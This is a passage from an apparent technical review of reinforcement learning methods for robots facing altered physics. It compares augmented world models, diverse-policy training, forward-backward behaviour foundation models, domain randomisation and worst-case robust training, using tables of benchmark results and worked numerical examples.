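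Better target actions would not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) gave an imitation agent demonstrations from experts in 50, 100 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, but let it practise only in normal gravity. It therefore never experienced the effects of the demonstrated actions in the other two. The agent did better in changed gravity than one given only normal-gravity demonstrations, but the researchers still found its performance unsatisfactory.

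### Altering the predictions of a learned model

*Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (Ball, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AugWM, which exposes an agent to varied physics without collecting new data. AugWM learns a world model from one dataset, then varies the physics inside that model. It is a borderline case of nominal-only training, because the data come from one set of physics but the policy trains on many distorted versions of it.

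AugWM builds on MOPO, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model and lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Several networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the recorded steps.
2. The policy starts from recorded states and runs inside the model for one or five steps at a time, depending on the dataset.
3. For each training step (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm draws a scaling vector *v* with one entry per state variable, each between 0.5 and 1.5. It then replaces the next state with s + v(s′ − s), entry by entry.
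4. The policy trains on the altered steps and receives *v* as an extra input.

If the model predicts that the robot will speed up by 0.2 m/s and the matching entry of *v* is 0.5, the robot speeds up by only 0.1 m/s in the altered step, roughly as a heavier robot might.

Scaling the change in state alters the next state less than scaling the whole next state does. If a joint moves from 2.0 to 2.1 radians, applying a factor of 1.2 to the change gives a new angle of 2.12, while applying it to the state gives 2.52. Ball and colleagues tested three versions on HalfCheetah, another simulated two-legged runner. Scaling the change helped most, followed by scaling the next state. Scaling both the current and next states made performance worse than MOPO's.

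At test time nobody tells the agent the correct *v*, so it starts with a vector of ones, which stands for nominal physics. As it moves, a simple linear model learns to predict the change in state from the current state. The agent then estimates

v ≈ change predicted by the linear model / change predicted by the nominal world model

It starts using this estimate after 300 steps and limits each entry to between 0.93 and 1.07. The policy's weights stay frozen, and the agent needs no practice episodes or rewards, but it does use data from the current episode to fit the linear model.

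Ball and colleagues set HalfCheetah's mass and damping separately to seven values between 0.25 and 1.75 times normal, which gives 49 combinations. For Walker2d, a simulated walker, they used five values between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives 25. The datasets came from a random policy, a partly trained policy ("medium"), the whole training history of an improving agent ("mixed"), and a combination that included expert data. The table gives the mean return over all the combinations and five seeds:

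| Dataset | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, AugWM | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, AugWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium-expert | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

On HalfCheetah, the gain ranged from almost nothing with medium data to 81 per cent with medium-expert data. Five of the eight gains were statistically significant. Unmodified MOPO matched its published return at normal mass and damping, but its return was below 1,000 in some altered settings.

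These averages include the nominal setting, so part of any gain could come from a better policy there. Ball and colleagues also trained AugWM for 900 rounds and MOPO for 400, because training with the extra input took longer to converge. Training both for 900 rounds would have made the comparison cleaner.

Most of the improvement came from altering the model's predictions during training. With the mixed HalfCheetah data, estimating *v* at test time raised the average score by only about 80 points compared with always giving the agent a vector of ones. The agent can use the estimate only after 300 steps, and the limits allow a change of at most 7 per cent.

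The estimate seemed more useful when mass and damping changed together in the middle of a run. After 500 steps, Ball and colleagues reduced HalfCheetah's mass to 0.75 times normal and its damping to 0.5 times normal. MOPO kept applying the old forces, fell forward and earned far less. AugWM's return also dropped at first, but once it had learned a new estimate, it earned more than before the change.

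The method's performance also depended on the type of change. On a four-legged ant with one disabled leg, MOPO's return was 1,370, while AugWM's was 1,572 with a vector of ones and 1,680 with its own estimate. On HalfCheetah with an enlarged body part, AugWM's return fell from 5,194 with the vector of ones to 4,968 with the estimate, still above MOPO's 4,891. A linear model may be too simple for changes in body shape, or scaling the predicted changes in state may not reproduce their effects well.

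AugWM's training steps don't quite match how any real body changes. It scales position and speed independently, so a joint can move further in one step while its speed falls. The scaling factors also change at every step, whereas a robot's mass normally stays the same. Jeen describes a general difficulty with such augmentations, which have to be large enough to produce different behaviour but still correspond to possible physics. AugWM helped despite not meeting the second condition, perhaps because the policy learned to correct many kinds of prediction error.

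### Successors to augmented world models

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) replace random scaling with the laws of physics in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*. Their method still collects steps in only one context, c₀, but shifts each recorded next state to where it would approximately be in a nearby context c:

altered s′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c)(c − c₀)

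It corrects the reward in a similar way. The derivative measures how much the next state changes for each unit of extra mass, for example. For smooth physics and suitably smooth policies, they prove that the error in the resulting values grows with the square of the change in context.

In the simulation lemma example, the 10-kilogram block ended up moving at 0.01 m/s, and the derivative of its speed with respect to mass is −0.001 m/s per kilogram. For an 11-kilogram block, the method predicts 0.009 m/s, within about 1 per cent of the true 0.00909 m/s. For a 20-kilogram block, it predicts zero, but the true speed is 0.005 m/s. The method can therefore be very accurate for small changes but fail when the mass doubles.

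On a simulated pendulum with altered gravity, the method consistently beat ordinary training and sometimes beat training in real variations close to the nominal setting. But it needs the derivatives of the physics during training. Its policy also takes the true context as an input, so someone has to know the gravity or mass at test time. The cheetah and ant tests changed the target speed or direction, so they don't show whether the method can handle altered bodies.

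An adversary can also choose how to alter the model. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the policy to maximise its return while adapting the world model towards predictions that lower that return. The method needs no data from altered physics. They developed it after observing that small adversarial noise in the environment could badly damage policies trained in a learned model.

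Other recent methods don't train only on nominal data. *MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the altered physics from a large nominal dataset and a small one from the altered environment. It reports an average improvement of 44 per cent over earlier methods when gravity or friction changes. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps training its world model during the test, so its results aren't zero-shot either.

*JEPA-TTT* tested a frozen model on a task called PushT after rotating the agent's commands, so that each one moved it in a different direction from the one it had learned. The frozen model scored 0.08. A model trained on 3,000 episodes with the rotation scored 0.57, so the task was still possible. Updating the frozen model at test time raised its score to 0.49 at best. Training with a few scaling factors between 0.5 and 1.5 probably wouldn't have prepared the model for this change, because scaling a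 movement along each axis can't turn it by 90 degrees.

### Several solutions to one task

An agent can also prepare for altered physics by learning more than one way to do the same task. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) compares this to knowing several paths through a forest in case the shortest is blocked. Maximum-entropy training can preserve alternatives within one policy. The paper's method, SMERL, instead trains a separate policy for each of several values of *z*, all in the same nominal environment.

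SMERL looks for policies that are as different as possible but still nearly as good as the best one. Each step earns the reward

r + α[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

The second part applies only if the policy's return is within a chosen distance of the best known return. A separate network, q, predicts from the state which policy is acting, and p(z) is the probability of picking that policy at random. With five policies, the bonus is α log 5, or 1.61α, when q assigns probability 1 to the correct policy, and zero when its prediction is no better than chance. The bonus therefore rewards policies for visiting recognisably different states.

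At test time, each of the five policies runs for one episode in the altered environment, and the agent keeps the one with the highest return. The networks stay frozen, but zero-shot transfer allows no such trials, so the method is few-shot, as Kumar and colleagues call it. The trials also require a way to measure reward, and on a real robot they could involve several falls.

One of their tests shows how much depends on the trials. A simulated cheetah had to reach a goal while a brief force acted on one of its joints. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

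| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best without the force, so a zero-shot agent would probably use it. At a force of 500 it scored −670, while policy 3, the worst without the force, scored −284. The agent could find this out only by running the trial episodes. At a force of 900, all five did badly, and choosing between them made little difference.

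Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three bodies with obstacles, brief forces and temporary motor failures, using three seeds. It was at least as robust as soft actor-critic in every combination of body and disturbance. However, five ordinary soft actor-critic policies, given the same trials, also beat a single one in most tests, so some of the benefit comes from being able to choose a policy after a trial. Adding the diversity bonus without the condition on return worked better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed.

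BFMs already contain a large family of policies, and one could select among them by trial in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues instead choose *z* before the agent encounters the altered physics, which avoids the trials but relies on an assumed worst case.

The theory behind SMERL applies much better to a blocked path than to a heavier body. It covers altered environments whose best policy is also nearly optimal in nominal physics and produces the same movements in both. An obstacle meets these conditions if the detour around it is only slightly longer than the direct route. Doubling a walker's mass violates the second condition because the same motor commands then produce different movements.

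## What does varied physics in pretraining add, and what does it cost?

Developers who can simulate a heavier walker can add it to the pretraining data. Agents pretrained on several versions of the physics usually do well in conditions between those versions and less well outside them. They benefit most when they can work out which version they are in. Otherwise, they have to compromise across all the versions, which can lower their performance even in physics they have trained on.

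### Half and one and a half times normal mass

Jeen and colleagues pretrained agents on pooled data from bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times normal. The standard FB agent sees only the current state, while a version called FB-M also has a memory. The oracle is a standard FB agent. These are the overall scores for four tasks and five training runs:

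| Body | Mass and damping at test | FB | FB-M | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Normal | 476 | 453 | 474 |
| Quadruped | Normal | 551 | 767 | 729 |
| Walker | Normal | 637 | 635 | 637 |
| Cheetah | Doubled | 369 | 586 | 516 |
| Quadruped | Doubled | 333 | 704 | Slightly below 704 |
| Walker | Doubled | 316 | 478 | 555 |

At normal values, FB without memory matched the oracle on the cheetah and the walker but reached 76 per cent of the oracle's score on the quadruped. At doubled values, it scored below the oracle on all three.

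Memory helped most on the quadruped, where it raised the score by 39 per cent at normal values and by more than 100 per cent at doubled values. On the walker at doubled values, flipping improved most, from 86 to 336, close to the oracle's 370. The gain on the cheetah is less certain, because both agents' scores varied by about 140 points between training runs. FB-M's lead over two of the oracles is probably due to the oracles' poor training data, which doesn't affect the comparison between FB and FB-M.

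The oracle for normal values is itself a nominal-only agent, so the top half of the table also shows how much training on varied physics reduced performance in nominal physics. On the cheetah and the walker, an agent that had never trained at normal mass did as well at that mass as one trained only on it. On the quadruped, varied training reduced the FB agent's performance by 24 per cent, and adding memory removed that loss.

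The study doesn't report how the normal-mass oracle performs on the doubled body, so we can't tell how much the varied data added. Two-setting agents perform poorly at doubled values, but a nominal-only agent might have done worse.

Jeen and colleagues also gave a standard FB agent its last four observations and actions as one long input. This lowered its score in five of the six cases and helped only on the walker with doubled mass and damping, so more inputs alone don't explain the benefit of memory. They didn't examine whether FB-M's memory encodes mass, so we can't be sure it works by estimating the physics. Pretraining with memory also took about 20 hours per body on one graphics card, instead of 6.

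### Why pooled data can mislead FB

FB can do badly with data from varied physics because its loss treats every recorded step as if it came from the same physics. When the same action has different results under different physics, the best fit is an average. Bobrin and colleagues call the resulting confusion between policies "interference".

If half the data at the icy fork come from good ice and half from bad, FB averages over the two and estimates a value of 0.587 for the short route and 0.590 for the long one, so it always takes the long route. That is the right choice on bad ice, but on good ice it lowers expected return by about 0.18.

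Averaging is more harmful in a maze. Suppose a door is open in half of the training layouts and the agent observes only its own coordinates. In the pooled data, half of all steps into the doorway succeed. FB models the door as opening at random on each attempt, so it predicts that a few pushes will get the agent through. If the door is closed for the whole episode, the agent keeps pushing, because its coordinates stay the same and so it keeps choosing the same action.

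This is consistent with what Bobrin and colleagues found in four-room mazes with randomly placed doors. FB learned almost the same values for every layout, and its policy steered the agent into walls. It reached the goal in 25 per cent of episodes in layouts from its training data, against 18 per cent for an agent that moved at random.

FB's low scores in these experiments are not direct evidence about agents pretrained only on nominal physics, because those agents' data contain no conflicting results to average. Bobrin and colleagues did not pretrain an agent on a single version and test it in the others, so we can't tell whether such an agent would have done better or worse.

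### Estimating the physics from a short run

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, gives the agent an estimate of the current physics. It works in three stages:

1. A transformer reads a set of recorded steps from one episode and summarises them in a vector *h*. It learns to do this by helping another network predict each next state from the state, the action and *h*. The same *h* has to serve for the whole episode, so it is useful for storing whatever stays constant, such as the wind.
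2. FB pretraining then proceeds as usual, except that F also receives *h*. It can therefore make different predictions for the same state and action in different winds.
3. At test time, an exploratory policy makes one run in the new environment without rewards. The transformer computes *h* from that run, and all the networks stay frozen.

The transformer ignores the order of the steps because the wind doesn't depend on it. It also needs no environment labels.

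A second version, Rotation-FB, changes how pretraining chooses task vectors. Standard FB draws many of them evenly from all directions, so the same *z* has to represent a policy in every wind. Rotation-FB draws each *z* from a cluster around the current *h*. Different winds then use different regions of task-vector space, which reduces interference between them. The developer has to choose how tight the clusters are, because loose clusters overlap and very tight ones leave little variety among the policies for each wind.

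The paper also bounds how far the agent's return can fall short of the best possible. The bound adds two kinds of error. The first is the error that even the best F and B of a given size would make in the hardest training environment, and adding another environment cannot reduce it. The second comes from limited data and imperfect training, and it may shrink if the new environment brings more data, so adding an environment can raise or lower the bound.

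With clusters, the first error depends on the number of environments in the largest cluster, not the total number. But the proof assumes that each cluster has its own network parameters, while the real agent uses one network for all clusters. Both errors concern the training environments, so only experiments can show how the agent performs in new ones.

Bobrin and colleagues tested four-room mazes, an ant-like robot in wind, and a robot-arm benchmark called Scene with varied friction. The ant trained with 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle, and the four new directions came from the remaining quarter. Training friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, and test friction from 0.1 to 0.3. Maze scores are success rates:

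| Agent | Mazes, training | Mazes, new | Wind, training | Wind, new | Friction, training | Friction, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| FB with environment label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

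The agent with an environment label shows that removing interference between training environments is not enough for transfer to new ones. Its extra input has one entry for each training environment, set to 1 for the current environment and 0 for the rest. This removes the interference, and the agent scored higher than all the others in its training environments. But a new wind has no entry, and the labels contain no information about which winds are similar. In new winds the agent's score fell from 780 to 50, and with new friction it dropped to zero.

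Belief-FB and Rotation-FB can do better because *h* comes from the robot's motion. When Bobrin and colleagues plotted *h* for the ant, the points lay almost on a circle, in the same order as the wind directions. Wind directions absent from training also fell in the right places on the circle, so F gets a sensible input for them too.

The wind scores make the transfer look better than it was, though. An agent that acted at random scored −190 in the training winds and 250 in the new ones, possibly because the new winds pushed the ant in the direction that earned reward. Standard FB therefore did no better than random behaviour in the new winds. Rotation-FB beat random behaviour by 930 points in the training winds but by only 390 in the new ones, although these differences are rough because the random agent's score varied so much. In the friction test, which is closer to the altered physics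 a robot would meet, Rotation-FB retained 79 per cent of its score and standard FB retained half.

The need for an exploratory run is a drawback. In the mazes, performance was poor when the transformer received less than a full episode of 100 steps, and longer runs did not improve it further. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration could miss the states that distinguish one environment from another. This would be a particular problem for a legged robot, which tends to fall over when it acts at random, because data from a robot lying on the floor may contain very little about how its feet grip.

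### Why domain randomisation makes agents cautious

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return over randomly drawn physical parameters *c*:

maximise E[J(π, c)] over policies π

An agent that can't observe *c* and has no memory has to use one rule for every version of the physics, and that rule is rarely the best one for the nominal version.

The unstable system from the section on theory, x′ = 1.1x + bu with motor strength b, shows the trade-off. At the nominal strength of 1, the policy u = −1.1x removes the whole distance x in one step. Now suppose training draws b evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. A policy of the form u = −kx leaves

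x′ = (1.1 − bk)x

and the average squared distance after one step is smallest when k is 0.64.

This gentler policy is slower in nominal physics, where it still has 46 per cent of the distance left after one step, while the nominal policy has none. But it does better when the motor is 2.5 times as strong as normal. It then halves the distance with each step, while the nominal policy overshoots and increases it by 65 per cent.

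An agent with memory can avoid most of this performance loss. After one cautious step, it knows x, u and x′, so it can calculate b = (x′ − 1.1x)/u. Its next action can then be −1.1x′/b, which brings the system to zero on the second step for any b. A real robot has many unknown parameters and noisy sensors, so its estimate would be slower and less exact. But the example shows how memory can help an agent trained on varied physics: it can estimate the physics it faces and adapt its actions, instead of using one compromise for every case.

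Randomised training also lowered the top speed of the Laikago robot. Such a loss of speed brings no benefit if the real motor always has the nominal strength, because the gentler policy is then slower on every attempt and never prevents a failure.

### A humanoid trained with varied physics

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained *BFM-Zero*, an FB-based behaviour foundation model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. During training they varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 5 per cent and moved the torso's centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres. They also varied friction and joint offsets, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensors. The policy receives a short history of sensor readings and actions. The networks that evaluate it during training also receive exact information from the simulator that the real robot wouldn't have.

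In simulation, Li and colleagues compared this model with an idealised version that trained in fixed physics and received the exact information everywhere, including in its policy. Lower errors and higher returns are better:

| Model and test | Error when following a motion | Return on reward tasks | Error when reaching a pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact information, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
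| Robot's sensors, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| Robot's sensors, varied physics in a second simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |

The model for the real robot was 2.5 per cent worse than the idealised model at following motions, 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 per cent worse on reward tasks. The idealised model had better information and was tested in easier, fixed physics. Each difference could account for part of the gap, so these figures don't isolate how much randomisation reduces performance.

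Some of the loss on reward tasks may also come from task inference, because the model computed *z* from states sampled under varied physics. Li and colleagues found that a few samples gave very poor policies for standing still. Returns were higher when they computed *z* from recorded human motions, which contain no randomised physics. The networks may therefore be better at these tasks than their scores indicate, and choosing better states could recover some of the loss without further training.

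Moving to a second simulator changed each score by less than 7 per cent, which Li and colleagues credit to the varied training and the history of sensor readings. But they didn't run the idealised model there, so we don't know how much worse a model trained in fixed physics would have done. The same model worked on the real G1, where it followed dances, reached poses and got up after people had pulled it to the ground. They didn't test a version without randomisation on the real robot either.

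### Training against the worst version

Domain randomisation weights every version of the physics equally, so an agent can get a high average score while failing badly in a few versions. Training can instead concentrate on the versions where the agent does worst.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, built this into the way an agent learns values. Their agent acts only in the nominal environment. After each action, the simulator also calculates where that action would have led in three versions of the physics, and the agent learns from the least favourable result:

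target = r + γ × min over k of Q(s′ₖ, a′ₖ)

Here s′ₖ is the next state in version k, and a′ₖ is the action that the policy would take there. A milder variant averages the three values instead of taking the minimum. Both methods use varied physics in training, even though the agent never acts in it.

The experiments covered nine simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The test versions were often well outside the training range. The walker, for example, trained with thighs of up to 25 centimetres and was tested with thighs of 35 to 40. The worst-case agent outperformed the nominal-only agent on all nine tasks, and the milder variant did so on every task except the cheetah.

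The worst-case agent learns from three next states per action, so it might have performed better only because it had more data. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the nominal-only agent for three times as many episodes on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. The extra training didn't improve its performance in altered physics and sometimes made it worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment.

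More nominal data did help the walker BFM that had only 100,000 steps, but that model hadn't yet learned its tasks well. Once an agent is competent in nominal physics, more of the same data may not help it much in other physics.

On the same two tasks, both the worst-case agent and the milder variant clearly outperformed domain randomisation with the same three versions. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to their agents training against an adversary, whereas domain randomisation only adds more varied data. That explanation fits the worst-case agent better than the milder variant, which averages over the versions much as domain randomisation does. The difference could instead come from where the agents collected their data, since the randomised agent acted in all three versions and the others acted only in the nominal one.

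Worst-case training doesn't always produce a more cautious policy. In the motor example, the policy with the best worst case has a k of 0.73, while the policy that is best on average has a k of 0.64. The first leaves at most 73 per cent of the distance for any motor in the range, compared with 78 per cent for the second. It also does better in nominal physics, where it leaves 37 per cent instead of 46. But if one version in the range is almost impossible, an agent that trains for it alone may neglect all the others.

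Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, look for a middle way between the average and the worst case. Their method, RAPO, trains with a collection of simulators that have different physical parameters. It gives simulator k a weight of

wₖ ∝ ρₖ exp(−βJₖ)

where ρₖ is its original weight and Jₖ is the current policy's return in it. A larger β puts more weight on the simulators where the policy does badly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new weights have moved from the original ones, and a fixed budget limits it.

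Suppose a policy gets a return of 900 with a light body, 700 with a normal one and 200 with a heavy one. With equal weights, the average is 600. With β = 0.002, the weights become 15, 23 and 62 per cent, and the weighted average falls to 421. The KL divergence from equal weights is 0.18, whereas putting all the weight on the heavy body would raise it to log 3, or 1.10. Limiting this divergence therefore makes the agent practise mostly with the heavy body while still practising with the others.

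RAPO also makes the value of each individual step more pessimistic. It samples several possible next states and calculates

max over η of { −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηV(s′))] − ε/η }

which is the lowest average value of V that an adversary could produce with a KL budget of ε. For two equally likely next states worth 10 and 0, the ordinary average is 5. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to 72 per cent, which lowers the average to 2.8. Taking the minimum, as Mankowitz and colleagues do, would give 0. Finding the best η at every step would be slow, so RAPO trains a small network to predict it.

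RAPO samples these next states from simulators with different parameters, because a single deterministic simulator would leave the adversary nothing to vary. An adversary with a KL budget can only change the probabilities of next states that the simulators produce. Kim and Sreenath argue that their formulation guards against more than the sampled simulators, and it does cover new mixtures of their results. However large its budget, though, the adversary can't introduce a fault that none of the simulators includes, such as a sticking motor.

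Domain randomisation spreads training evenly over easy and hard versions of the physics, which Kim and Sreenath say makes policies inefficient or overly cautious. They developed RAPO to address this, and report that it outperformed earlier robust methods and transferred better to physics outside the training range, while preserving performance inside it.

### Which parameters to vary

Variation is most useful for properties that developers can't measure in advance or that change while the robot is in use. A robot that carries parcels will have different loads, and one that works outdoors will encounter wet ground. But a motor's response time may stay close to its measured value. In the drone experiments, randomising physical properties around their correct values made tracking worse.

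Choosing a different nominal setting can sometimes help as much as varying the physics. Mankowitz and colleagues usually used the smallest value in the training range as the nominal one, such as the shortest pole. When they moved it to the middle or top of the range, closer to the test settings, the nominal-only agent improved. On the pole-balancing task, it then did about as well as the robust agents. On the pendulum, the middle setting was still far from the test settings, and the robust agent kept a large lead. Measuring the real robot's physics more accurately can therefore replace variation when one setting describes the robot well, but not when the robot has to work in several settings.

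Adaptation also depends on whether the agent can detect a parameter in time. A walking agent with memory can feel an extra load from its first step and adjust before it falls. It can't detect a patch of ice until a foot is already on it, so some caution may be the best that any agent can do. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on a surface that switched between asphalt and ice within an episode. They report reliable transfer to a more detailed simulator with sudden changes in friction. An agent whose training surface changes only between episodes gets no practice at responding to a sudden change.

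### How wide a range, and what happens beyond it

The training range should reach the conditions the robot is likely to meet, but extending it much further can hurt performance. Mankowitz and colleagues first trained the pendulum agent with arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and tested it with arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Its performance improved as they moved the longest training arm closer to the test lengths. In the pole-balancing task, the test poles were 2.0 to 2.3 metres long. When they raised the longest training pole to 3.5 metres, the robust agent did worse than with a training pole closer to the test lengths, but still much better than the nominal-only agent.

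A range can also be too wide for any single rule. In the motor example, a policy of the form u = −kx can stabilise every motor in the range only if the strongest is less than 21 times as strong as the weakest. Beyond that, any k is too weak for the weakest motor or too strong for the strongest. An agent with memory doesn't face this limit, because it can measure b and adjust.

Training on more versions of an environment within the same range eventually adds little. In the maze experiments by Bobrin and colleagues, Belief-FB improved quickly up to about 25 training layouts, and further layouts added less than 3 per cent. The number of versions needed probably depends on how many things vary at once. Two masses may be enough to learn how mass affects a cheetah, but a humanoid's mass, friction, delays and joint offsets can combine in far more ways.

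Outside the range of physics it was trained on, an agent has to extrapolate, much like one trained only on nominal physics. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a 4-kilogram weight to the G1's torso while the robot tried to stand on one leg. Training had varied the mass of each part by only 5 per cent, so the torso would have had to weigh at least 80 kilograms for the added weight to fall within the range. With the *z* from ordinary task inference, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds.

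They then added 4 kilograms to the simulated torso and searched for a better *z* over 20 rounds, keeping all the networks frozen. With the new *z*, the real robot balanced on one leg for more than 15 seconds. Unlike the robust search by Agrawal and colleagues, this search used simulated episodes in the altered physics, so the developers had to know the load beforehand. But the pretrained model already contained a policy that could handle a weight far outside its training range, and ordinary task inference had failed to select it.
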